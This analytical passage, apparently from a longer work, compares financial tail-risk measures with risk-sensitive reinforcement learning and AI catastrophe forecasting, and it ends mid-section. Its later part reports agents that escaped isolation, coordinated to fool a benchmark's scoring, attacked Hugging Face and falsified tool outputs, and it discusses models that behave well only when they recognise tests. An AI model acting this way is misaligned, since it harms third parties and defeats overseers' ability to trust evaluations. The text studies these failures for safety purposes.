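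He proposed combining the position-based calculations he also recommends for hedge funds with many different scenarios, and letting experienced people overrule the results. This would have revealed the risk of a large holding of super senior tranches, but only if someone had listed the relevant scenario and the holding had appeared in the data. UBS met neither condition. Turner's point about shared reactions is harder to address because no bank can see all the other banks' positions.

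### Stressed value at risk and expected shortfall

In July 2009, the Basel Committee, where banking regulators agree on international standards, added a second VaR to the capital rules. A bank must calculate VaR for its current positions as usual, then again with market data from a year of severe stress, such as 2008. Its capital requirement for trading losses depends on the sum of the two. This stops a calm year from lowering the whole requirement, which deals with Turner's first problem. But stressed VaR still ignores the size of losses beyond the chosen quantile, and it is realistic for a new product only if the bank can credibly estimate how that product would have behaved in the stressful year.

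The committee went further in rules it issued in 2016 and revised in 2019. Banks that use their own models are to replace 99 per cent VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases. They must still base the calculation on a period of stress, and must assume that some positions would take much longer than ten days to sell. For most securitised products, including the kind that caused UBS's heavy losses, banks must use a standard formula instead of their own models.

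For normal returns, replacing VaR with expected shortfall makes almost no difference, since expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 2.91 standard deviations and VaR is 2.62, so expected shortfall is about 11 per cent higher.

Switzerland, Japan and Canada already apply these rules. The European Union has postponed them twice, most recently to January 2027. Britain chose the same date for most of its new capital rules, and in July 2025 its regulator proposed delaying the rules for banks' own models by another year. American regulators published a proposal in 2023 and decided to rewrite it after banks strongly opposed it. On these timetables, the older combination of VaR and stressed VaR still sets the capital requirement for many of the largest banks in October 2026.

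Expected shortfall would not always reveal the danger either. Suppose one trading desk has normally distributed daily results with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $30 million. Another loses $2 billion on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years, but its results on all other days have a standard deviation of $10 million.

| | First desk | Second desk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | $70 million | $23 million |
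| 97.5% expected shortfall | $70 million | $31 million |
| Expected shortfall from a record without the rare loss | $70 million | $23 million |

The rare loss occurs on only 0.4 per cent of the worst 2.5 per cent of days, so it adds $8 million to the average loss on those days. Even if the bank knew the probabilities exactly, the second desk would need less than half as much capital as the first. In practice the bank would probably not know about the rare loss, because the worst 2.5 per cent of a 250-day record is only about six days.

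## Variance penalties for learning agents that face rare disasters

People who train learning agents have tried most of the risk measures that banks use, and they have much the same trouble with rare losses. They also have a problem that banks do not, because an agent's developer decides which events count as losses and how large those losses are. Some ordinary design choices remove most of a disaster's loss from the agent's return before any risk measure is applied.

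### What the penalty was meant to achieve

García and Fernández write that risk-sensitive training should balance large rewards against avoiding catastrophes "even if they occur with very small probability". Maximising the expected return does not reliably do this, because a rare disaster barely lowers the average. The usual remedy subtracts β times a measure of risk from the expected return. The mean-variance criterion uses variance as that measure.

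There was some reason to expect variance penalties to work. In one test that García and Fernández describe, an agent could hold liquid assets or buy an illiquid one that sometimes defaulted. The agent that maximised expected return followed a risky policy. An agent with a cap on variance earned less but took less risk. A third agent maximised its Sharpe ratio and almost never bought the risky asset. This kind of problem suits a variance penalty, provided that defaults are frequent enough to show up in training.

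García and Fernández credit Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005) with an early warning that a policy with a small variance can carry a large risk. García and Fernández's own list of limitations includes the neglect of rare disasters, the penalty on gains, and the use of variance in many problems where it does not describe the risk at all. They add that finding the best policy under the mean-variance criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

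The criterion can also lead an agent to lose rewards on purpose. Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis pointed out in 2011 that an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards can lower the variance by losing some of them, because this brings its total back towards the average.

### How training can hide a disaster

Policy B from the earlier example has a steady return of about 10 but loses 200 in one run out of 10,000. Suppose each run lasts 500 steps and B earns its ordinary return in rewards averaging 0.02 a step. Ordinary variation between runs contributes 1 to the variance of the return, and the rare loss contributes about 4, or four fifths of the total.

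A developer may clip rewards to between −1 and 1 so that a few extreme values do not destabilise learning. An accident that loses 200 in a single step then counts as a loss of 1. The squared loss falls from 40,000 to 1, so the accident adds only 0.0001 to the variance.

Clipping can disable a penalty that would otherwise have worked. If B's accident happened once in 1,000 runs, the mean-variance criterion with β = 0.1 would give B a score of 5.7, below the 9.1 of policy A, the safe policy whose ordinary rewards vary more. Clipping raises B's score to 9.9, above A's, which hardly changes because A's rewards are all small. With clipping, the agent also has no reason to prefer an accident that loses 20 to one that loses 2,000.

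Discounting has a similar effect on disasters that come late. Many training methods multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1 called the discount factor. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, for example, used a factor of 0.99 in tasks with up to 500 and up to 5,000 steps. At step 500 the weight is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

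so a loss of 200 counts as 1.3. The variance depends on the square of the weight, about 0.00004, and the accident therefore adds about 0.00017. Discounting shrinks B's ordinary scatter too. If rewards vary independently from step to step, their combined variance falls from 1 to about 0.10. But the accident's share of the total still drops from 80 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

This happens only if the disaster comes late. If the disaster is equally likely at every step, discounting shrinks its contribution and the ordinary scatter by the same factor, so its share remains 80 per cent. The agent also discounts from its current step, so at step 490 a loss at step 500 still has 90 per cent of its weight. Discounting mainly affects decisions the agent makes long before the disaster they cause, such as skipping maintenance.

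The third effect arises when ruin ends the run. A simulation often stops when a robot falls over or a firm goes bankrupt. Unless the developer adds a separate penalty for ruin, the agent loses only the rewards it would have earned afterwards. B loses 5 if the accident happens halfway through and nothing if it happens at the last step. If the agent instead receives a small penalty at every step, which developers use to make it finish quickly, ruin can raise its return by stopping these penalties early.

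| How training records the accident | Cost to the return | Added variance | Share of B's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 200 | 4 | 80% |
| Clipped to −1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| At step 500, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.00017 | 0.17% |
| Only by ending the run halfway | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |

Replacing variance with another risk measure, such as expected shortfall, does not help here because these measures are calculated from the same recorded return. The developer needs a separate record of actual losses, without clipping or discounting.

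### A steadier policy with a worse worst case

Ranking policies by variance can also give the wrong order when the return leaves nothing out. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two states and two actions. At each step the agent is equally likely to be in either state, whatever it did before. Its rewards are as follows, where h is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

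| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Action 2 | 4 + σh | 8 + σh |

An agent earns an average of 6 per step whether it always takes action 1 or always takes action 2. The variance per step is 16 for action 1 and 4 + σ² for action 2. By the variance criterion, action 2 is therefore safer whenever σ² is below 12. But action 1 never earns less than 2 per step, while the reward from action 2 can be arbitrarily low if the noise has no lower bound.

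The example is weaker than it looks if the noise is normal. Vadori and colleagues use σ = 0.16, so the noise would have to fall 12.5 standard deviations below its mean to push a single reward under 2. Action 2 is therefore the safer choice in practice, and ranking the two actions by variance gives the correct order.

The objection becomes serious when the noise is rare and large. Suppose σ = 3 and h is about −100 in one step out of 10,000 and 0.01 otherwise, so it still has mean zero and variance 1. Over ten steps, the variance is 160 for action 1 and 130 for action 2. Action 1 always earns between 20 and 100 in total. Action 2 usually earns between 40 and 80, but in about one run out of 1,000 its total falls below −200.

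Vadori and colleagues propose penalising only the difference between each reward and what one could have predicted from the state and the action. Action 1 then incurs no penalty, because its reward is certain once the agent knows the state. The penalty for action 2 is proportional to σ².

They tested this on an agent that could divide its money between a risky asset and a risk-free one. The risk-free rate varied with the state of the market, but the agent always knew it before investing. As β rose, the ordinary mean-variance agent bought less of both assets and eventually left its money uninvested. The agent with the new penalty moved its money into the risk-free asset, as a cautious investor should.

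However, the new penalty still averages the squared surprises. If all the scatter in policies A and B is unpredictable, the penalty is proportional to 9 for A and 5 for B, so it favours B, the policy that can end in ruin. The new penalty no longer counts predictable changes as risk, but it gives rare disasters no more weight than before.

### Where steadiness is the aim

In some applications, ordinary variation is the problem. Panda and colleagues argue that variance and expected shortfall address different concerns, since variance measures the overall spread and expected shortfall measures the tail. They say practitioners in manufacturing prefer the mean-variance criterion because it has one easily interpreted parameter and matches what engineers mean by process variability.

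They tested their method on a simulation of superconducting wire production, built from 58,240 sensor measurements. The agent adjusts a heater's current and voltage to make wire that can carry a high current without resistance. Wire that varies too much may fail to meet its specification. With β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the current the wire could carry late in each run fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes. The average fell by 6.3 per cent, which a manufacturer might well accept.

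The return over a whole run shows that the spread and the tail do not always improve together.

| β | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues prefer β = 0.01 and consider β = 1 too strong a penalty. But someone who cared mainly about bad runs would choose β = 1. It has the best average over the worst 10 per cent of runs and a higher mean return, although its standard deviation is larger. With β = 0.001, the standard deviation fell by a quarter, but the worst runs did not improve. Some of these differences may be noise, since each row is based on ten trained agents.

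The penalty did improve the tail at the three larger values of β. In this simulation the noise is normal, and it grows when the heater nears its limits or changes abruptly. The agent meets the danger often, and avoiding it reduces both the spread and the worst losses. The results are therefore little evidence about accidents that happen once in 10,000 runs. Each row summarises 400 test runs, which would have about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one such accident.

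The method would also be a poor choice for rare disasters because it caps its estimate of the variance. Panda and colleagues set the cap at a fraction of the average size of the agent's predicted returns, so that early errors do not overwhelm training. If that average were 10 and the cap were half of it, variances of 5 and 4,000 would incur the same penalty. The researchers report that the estimates stay well below the cap once training settles down, but their tasks contain no rare disaster that would push the estimates that high.

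The proof that training converges requires only that the variance estimate stay bounded, not that it approach the true variance. This makes the method simpler than earlier ones, which train a second network to predict the variance. It also means that convergence is not evidence that the agent has learned how variable its return is.

### A limit on the probability of error

Geibel and Wysotzki took a more direct approach. They defined certain states as error states, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, and measured a policy's risk by the probability of entering one. In the notation of García and Fernández, this risk is

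ρ = E[Σ γᵗcₜ]

where cₜ is 1 if the agent enters an error state at step t and 0 otherwise, and the run ends there. With γ = 1, ρ is exactly the probability of an error. The agent then looks for a policy with a high return whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user. Geibel and Wysotzki used this to control a feed tank with unpredictable inflows, which supplied a distillation column.

The approach easily separates A from B if someone knows the probabilities. A threshold of one error in 100,000 runs allows A and excludes B, however steady B is otherwise. Clipping does no harm because every error already counts as 1. Discounting would still give late errors too little weight, so γ in this formula should equal 1 even if the agent discounts its ordinary rewards.

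A learning agent has to estimate the probability of disaster from experience. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) objects that the algorithm must visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them, and that these errors include car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

Estimating B's accident rate takes about as much data as estimating its variance. For a standard error of a tenth of the rate, it takes about a million runs, which contain 100 accidents on average. Rejecting B may take far fewer, because a single accident in the first 10,000 runs would make a rate below 1 in 100,000 unlikely. Accepting A takes longer than rejecting B, since by the rule of three it would take 300,000 runs without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that A meets the threshold.

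A simulator can supply those runs if it reproduces the accident at a realistic rate. Otherwise the agent needs outside help. García and Fernández argue that an agent in a dangerous environment cannot avoid every undesirable state without external knowledge, because an agent exploring at random must enter such a state to learn that it is undesirable. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition started from networks that copied the policies of error-free teachers. Such demonstrations can keep an agent near familiar, safe behaviour, but García and Fernández caution that they do not by themselves prevent accidents when the agent explores further.

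Another kind of limit requires the agent to be able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability. A helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own, so this limit excludes crashes without assigning them a numerical penalty. It is close to the definition of ruin as an unrecoverable loss. The agent still has to know, or learn safely, which states it cannot leave.

### Expected shortfall and one run in a thousand

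An agent can instead maximise its average return in the worst share of runs, which is expected shortfall with the sign reversed. Whether this protects it from B's accident depends on how small that share is.

| Worst share of runs | Average return under A | Average return under B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 7.5 | B |
| 1% | 2.0 | 5.4 | B |
| 0.1% | −0.1 | −13 | A |
| 0.01% | −1.9 | −190 | A |

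When the average covers the worst 1 per cent of runs, accidents make up only a hundredth of them, and B's steadiness in the rest outweighs the accidents. The preference changes when the average covers roughly the worst 0.3 per cent. A developer who did not know the accident rate could not tell that 1 per cent was too large a share.

A smaller share leaves the agent fewer runs to learn from. At the 0.1 per cent level, the estimate uses one run in a thousand, so an agent that collects 1,000 runs before each policy update learns about the tail from only one of them. To get 100 runs in the tail, it needs 100,000 runs in all, and only about ten of those would contain B's accident.

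If the sample contains no accident, the estimate understates the risk, as a measured variance does. A sample of 1,000 runs of B has a 90 per cent chance of containing no accident, and its worst return will then usually be between 6 and 7. The worst return in 1,000 runs of A will usually be close to zero. So an agent that follows the 0.1 per cent criterion would usually prefer B based on its data, even though it would prefer A if it knew the true distributions.

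García and Fernández describe an early learning method that estimated the whole distribution of returns, which can be used to calculate expected shortfall at any level. It had been shown to work only on a simple problem with 14 states. More recent methods of this kind use neural networks and handle much larger problems, but a network trained without any examples of accidents has no data for predicting how likely they are.

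### Preparing for the worst case

A stricter approach is to judge each policy by its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger with two policies. Leaving out a later reward that both receive, the first has an expected return of 311 and a worst case of 44, and the second has 310 for both. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the first policy, while one that maximises the worst-case return chooses the second.

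Heger's learning rule keeps a value Q for every state and action and updates it by

Q ← min(Q, r + γ max Q′)

where r is the reward just received and max Q′ is the best value available in the next state. Since Q can only fall, the agent needs to see a disaster only once to remember it for good. That is a real advantage over methods that need repeated accidents. But the agent still has to see the first one, and it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 runs of B without doing so.

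The same rule makes the agent permanently avoid any bad outcome it has seen, however unlikely. Chris Gaskett tested the rule in a simulated world with a cliff, where actions sometimes went wrong, and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. He tried a compromise that mixes the best and worst values in the next state. With equal weights on the two, the agent was still about as pessimistic but sometimes reached its goal.

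Heger's own compromise ignores outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. This is another form of value at risk and has the same weakness. If the level is 1 in 1,000, the agent ignores B's accident.

Some compromise is necessary because different policies can have the same true worst case. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so the worst case for both A and B is an infinite loss. In practice, the developer must decide which outcomes are too unlikely to matter.

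Other worst-case methods consider a set of possible models of the environment and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. This protects the agent against errors in its estimated probabilities. It can work even if the data contain no accidents, but only if someone includes a model in which the accident happens, just as a bank's stress tests must include the crisis in their scenarios.

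### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to use more of the data. Choose a threshold u that a modest share of losses exceed. For a wide class of distributions, if u is high enough, the excess above it approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the loss, s sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail exponent is 1/ξ, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail. If k is the share of runs beyond u divided by the smaller share of interest, the estimated expected shortfall is

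u + (s / (1 − ξ)) × [1 + (k^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Suppose that losses exceed u in 1 per cent of runs, by an average of 3. The expected shortfall in the worst 0.1 per cent of runs is u + 13.4 if the tail exponent is 3, and u + 9.9 if the tail is thin (ξ = 0). For the worst 0.01 per cent, it is u + 35.8 with the heavier tail and u + 16.8 with the thin one. The further one extrapolates, the more the result depends on the tail's shape, which one has to estimate from moderate losses.

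*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this estimate to train neural networks. An earlier method by Davar, Godin and Garrido (2025) required a separate calculation for each adjustable number in the policy, which is impractical for a network with thousands of them. The new method calculates all the adjustments together. It uses a statistical test to choose among 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles of loss. If none passes, it uses the ordinary average of the worst losses instead.

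The first test used losses that followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, with a tail exponent of 2.5. The best policy was (2, −1). Starting from (4, −3) and using 2,000 losses per update, the method reached (1.99, −0.99) after 100 updates. Training on ordinary expected shortfall followed a similar path, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not that it works better than ordinary training.

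Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main test concerned an agent that has sold a call option, which obliges it to pay out if a share ends above 140. The share starts at 100, and the agent can adjust its holding on 63 trading days to offset a possible payout. The price moves gently most of the time but occasionally jumps, usually upwards by about half. They trained two otherwise identical networks to minimise expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases. One network used the ordinary estimate of that average, and the other used an estimate based on extreme value theory.

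They then tested both on 100,000 new price paths and on 3,000 paths selected from the 0.1 per cent with the largest payouts. The figures are the agent's losses after hedging.

| | Ordinary estimate | Extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| All paths: largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: median | 16.52 | 9.13 |
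| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two networks did about equally well on ordinary paths, with the same mean. On the extreme paths, the network that used extreme value theory had a 43 per cent lower average loss. It kept its advantage with anywhere from 50,000 to 400,000 training paths, although more data did not consistently improve either network.

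Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the comparison on selected paths does not show that overall risk fell by the same amount. In separate training runs, both methods ended with a similar expected shortfall on validation data, which is the quantity they were meant to minimise. The two samples are also hard to reconcile for the network trained with the ordinary estimate. About 100 of the 100,000 general paths should belong to the extreme group, and roughly five of those should have produced losses above 49.22. But the largest loss in the general sample was 50.09, which would be unlikely by chance.

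The task also gave the agents a good deal of information about the danger. The simulator generates jumps at a known average rate of one every ten years, so about 2.5 per cent of the three-month paths include at least one. A training set of 50,000 paths would contain about 1,250 such paths. Extreme value theory could be used to learn about the larger jumps from the smaller ones, because the same process generates both.

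The method also depends on a measured variance, because it finds ξ and s by matching the mean and variance of the excess losses. It keeps ξ between 0 and 0.5, which assumes that the variance of losses is finite. If the tail exponent is between 2 and 4, the measured variance of the excesses converges slowly, for the same reason that the measured variance of the returns does. If the exponent is below 2, the method cannot represent how fat the tail is.

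Policy B poses a more basic problem, because its ordinary runs contain no information about the accident. Suppose the developer has 1,000 accident-free runs and sets the threshold at the worst tenth. The fitted curve would give an average return of about 5 for the worst 0.01 per cent of runs, but the true average is −190. If the 1,000 runs included one accident and the curve still passed the statistical test, the estimate would drop to about −140.

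## How far the lessons from finance apply to catastrophes caused by AI

Some rare failures are easier to study in AI than in markets. A developer can give a language model the same request a thousand times, and can often calculate the probability of an answer the model has never given, whereas an investor cannot rerun August 1998 to find out how often it ends in ruin. But copies of one model can fail together, much as hedge funds with similar positions did, and there may be nobody who can absorb or reverse the damage.

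### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer might test a language model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions a day. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures cannot rule out failures that happen once in a million queries. But some queries that produce no harmful answer come closer to producing one than others do, and a count of failures ignores this.

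Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these near misses to make forecasts. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should lie near a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries.

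Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of this probability goes from −6 to −4, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should have one above about 1 in 60.

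Jones and colleagues tested this on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, using automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and usually checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the scores using only their mean and standard deviation, which directly tests how well variance predicts the tail. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

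| | Line through the highest scores | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a risk threshold | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was better on every measure, and it underestimated the danger less often. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to release, although a high one is a good reason to delay.

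The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) includes an experiment in which a test can miss a rare kind of query. A language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts are designed to be especially effective at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one. If the test misses them, the scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to the worst case, just as policy B's ordinary runs are a poor guide to its accident.

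This can happen with real users too. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real prompts marked as toxic and measured how likely the response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low in all eleven models they tested.

They propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a simulated world where an agent had to avoid rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to earn a higher return did. These were mostly artificial tasks, and the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

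A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model without a safeguard in the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their main method therefore blocks the parts of each update that would raise a risk score. With that safeguard, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Rewarding predictability, like penalising variance, requires a separate check for danger.

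Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searched for rare behaviour in stages instead of extrapolating. They studied two ways a model can waste computing time, by producing extremely long responses or by repeating itself. They generated random prompts, kept the 10% that led to the most extreme responses, generated variations on those, and repeated the process. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it took three rounds of selection before about a third of the prompts led to responses of 20,000 tokens (word fragments) or more. The estimated probability that a random prompt would lead to such a response was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one such response.

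Changing the distribution of prompts moved estimates by up to two orders of magnitude across the tests. For one Nvidia model, 55 per cent of the prompts from one artificial distribution led to overlong responses, compared with 0.9 per cent from another. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are not estimates of how often users would see these behaviours. The staged estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but the researchers did not validate estimates of much smaller probabilities. The search also depends on finding moderately bad responses that lead towards extreme ones, so it cannot work towards a failure that has no milder version, like B's accident.

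### Seven hundred agents in one attack

All these estimates are for a single model answering one query at a time. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a failure that such tests would have missed. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible.

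OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of their joint work went into finding a way to fool the benchmark's scoring program. This led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

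Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. The share taking part had been about 20 per cent before one agent showed that the attack could work. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

Tests of individual agents can miss this. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 1 per cent chance of joining an attack in any given run. If they decide independently, about 12 will join, and the number will almost never exceed 30. Now suppose instead that the agents join only in response to a shared trigger, which appears in one run out of 100 and makes all 1,200 join. Each agent's chance of joining is still 1 per cent, and the variance of its behaviour is still 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

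Agents that communicate can also recruit each other into an attack. Suppose each agent that joins persuades R others to join, on average. If R is below 1, an attack begun by one agent will involve 1/(1 − R) agents on average, which is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the attack can grow until few agents are left to recruit. Testers cannot measure R by testing an agent alone, however many times they repeat the test.

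Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, model both effects in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their model, adding more agents does not diversify away the risk from a fault in a shared model. Agents can also create a common risk without sharing a model if they defer to one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their numbers illustrative, so it shows how such failures could happen but not how likely they are.

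We cannot separate these causes in the Hugging Face attack either, because around 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model, but they also shared a benchmark, a repository and, often, an impossible task. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for help, so the 1,200 agents on the message board were not a random sample of those OpenAI had launched. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, which limits its analysis.

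Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Shared errors matter when models monitor one another. If three monitors each miss 1 per cent of attacks independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers one attack in 1,000, at least a thousand times as many get through.

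*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model agents in simulated financial markets, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. An error that many agents share can therefore grow from one step to the next, and a test with separate questions would not reveal this growth.

### Prices, records, buffers and rescuers

Markets have defences that may not exist in an AI catastrophe. Prices can provide early evidence of trouble, as they did when Goldman Sachs noticed the losses on its mortgage desk in 2006. They also put every loss in the same unit, whereas there is no agreed way to add up deaths, damage to institutions and a loss of human control. Even defining the variance of such losses would require a contested choice of weights.

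Banks also hold capital. Nagaraj and Lee explain its role with a standard property of monetary risk measures:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

In finance, each dollar of cash added to a position reduces the capital needed to support it by a dollar. Cash can offset losses this way because both are money, and because later income can make up for a financial loss. Arguably, nothing plays the same role for irreversible harm. A developer can set money aside for lawsuits, but that money would not reverse a global disaster.

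When LTCM ran out of capital, fourteen banks were still able to rescue it. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and its business survived. This kind of rescue requires someone outside the failure who can still act, and in a worldwide catastrophe there may be no such person.

Financial records are short, but Danielsson and colleagues could still study 259 banking crises. No AI catastrophe has been recorded, but this is weak evidence of safety, partly because the systems are new and partly because nobody would be collecting data after the worst outcomes. Smaller incidents can still be informative. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That is a personal judgement, and a serious incident may not resemble a catastrophe on a smaller scale. But the attack provided evidence about how agents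 behave together, which earlier estimates for single agents did not include.

Tests of an AI system may also be misleading because the system responds to being tested. During the attack, agents tried to alter the records that they expected the scoring program to check. METR found false tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Such behaviour makes a clean test record less informative, as does the separate problem of a system behaving well in a test and badly after release.

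Suppose an AI system behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 per cent of tests. Then only about 300 of 30,000 accident-free test runs are evidence of how it behaves outside tests. By the rule of three, 300 such runs rule out accident rates above about 1 in 100, while 30,000 would rule out rates above about 1 in 10,000. A developer who doesn't know how many tests the system recognised cannot make this correction.

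Finance has a milder version of the problem, because the payout of a put option doesn't depend on whether someone is measuring it. Traders do change their positions in response to risk limits, however, and the manager in Basak and Shapiro's model leaves uninsured exactly the losses that his limit ignores.

### Whether expected loss survives fat tails

One response is to replace variance with a single number that measures the tail, such as expected shortfall. Jones and colleagues' results support this when near misses contain information about the failure. Expected shortfall can also be used with more distributions, because it and the expected loss are finite whenever the tail exponent is above 1, whereas variance is finite only when the exponent is above 2. If the exponent is 1 or less, all three are infinite.

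In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can happen with catastrophes, and called the result the dismal theorem. He included runaway computer systems among the dangers comparable to climate change. He asked how much consumption society should give up today to be sure of having one more unit in the future. The answer depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is the value of an extra unit averaged over all possible outcomes. An extra unit is worth far more to people who have almost nothing.

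Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let its marginal utility be C^−η, where η is a measure of risk aversion. For a simple illustration, suppose that the chance of C falling below c is c^k, for c between 0 and 1. If we ignore outcomes below some floor m, the expected marginal utility is

∫ₘ¹ c^−η · kc^(k−1) dc

With η = 2 and k = 3, this equals 3(1 − m), which never exceeds 3. With k = 1, it equals 1/m − 1, which is 99 if the floor is a hundredth of today's consumption, 999,999 if it is a millionth, and infinite if there is no floor.

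Setting k = 1 is extremely pessimistic, since it implies a 1 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of consumption. But Weitzman did not need such a pessimistic assumption. Suppose the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, but we have to estimate its standard deviation from a limited record. Under standard assumptions, allowing for the error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution. The chance that C falls below c then shrinks more slowly than any power of c, and the expected marginal utility is infinite for every positive η. A longer record makes the tail thinner, but the expected marginal utility remains infinite for any finite record.

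William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It requires the utility of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of a fatal asteroid impact, but real societies don't. He therefore thought ordinary economic analysis could still handle many catastrophic risks.

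Nordhaus is right that the expected loss is finite if the worst outcome is limited. Weitzman accepted that some limit exists, but stressed that the answer depends heavily on it. In the example with k = 1, lowering the floor from a hundredth to a millionth multiplies the answer by about 10,000, and we can't determine the right floor from records of past consumption.

Suppose the worst outcome from AI has a probability p and would cause a finite loss V. The expected loss from it is pV, which varies by a factor of 10,000 if estimates of p range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. The expected loss can still help in choosing between safety measures. If two measures cost the same, the one that reduces p by more is better, whatever V is. The expected loss is much less useful for deciding whether to release a system at all, because that requires comparing pV with the benefits.

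### Forbidding the outcome

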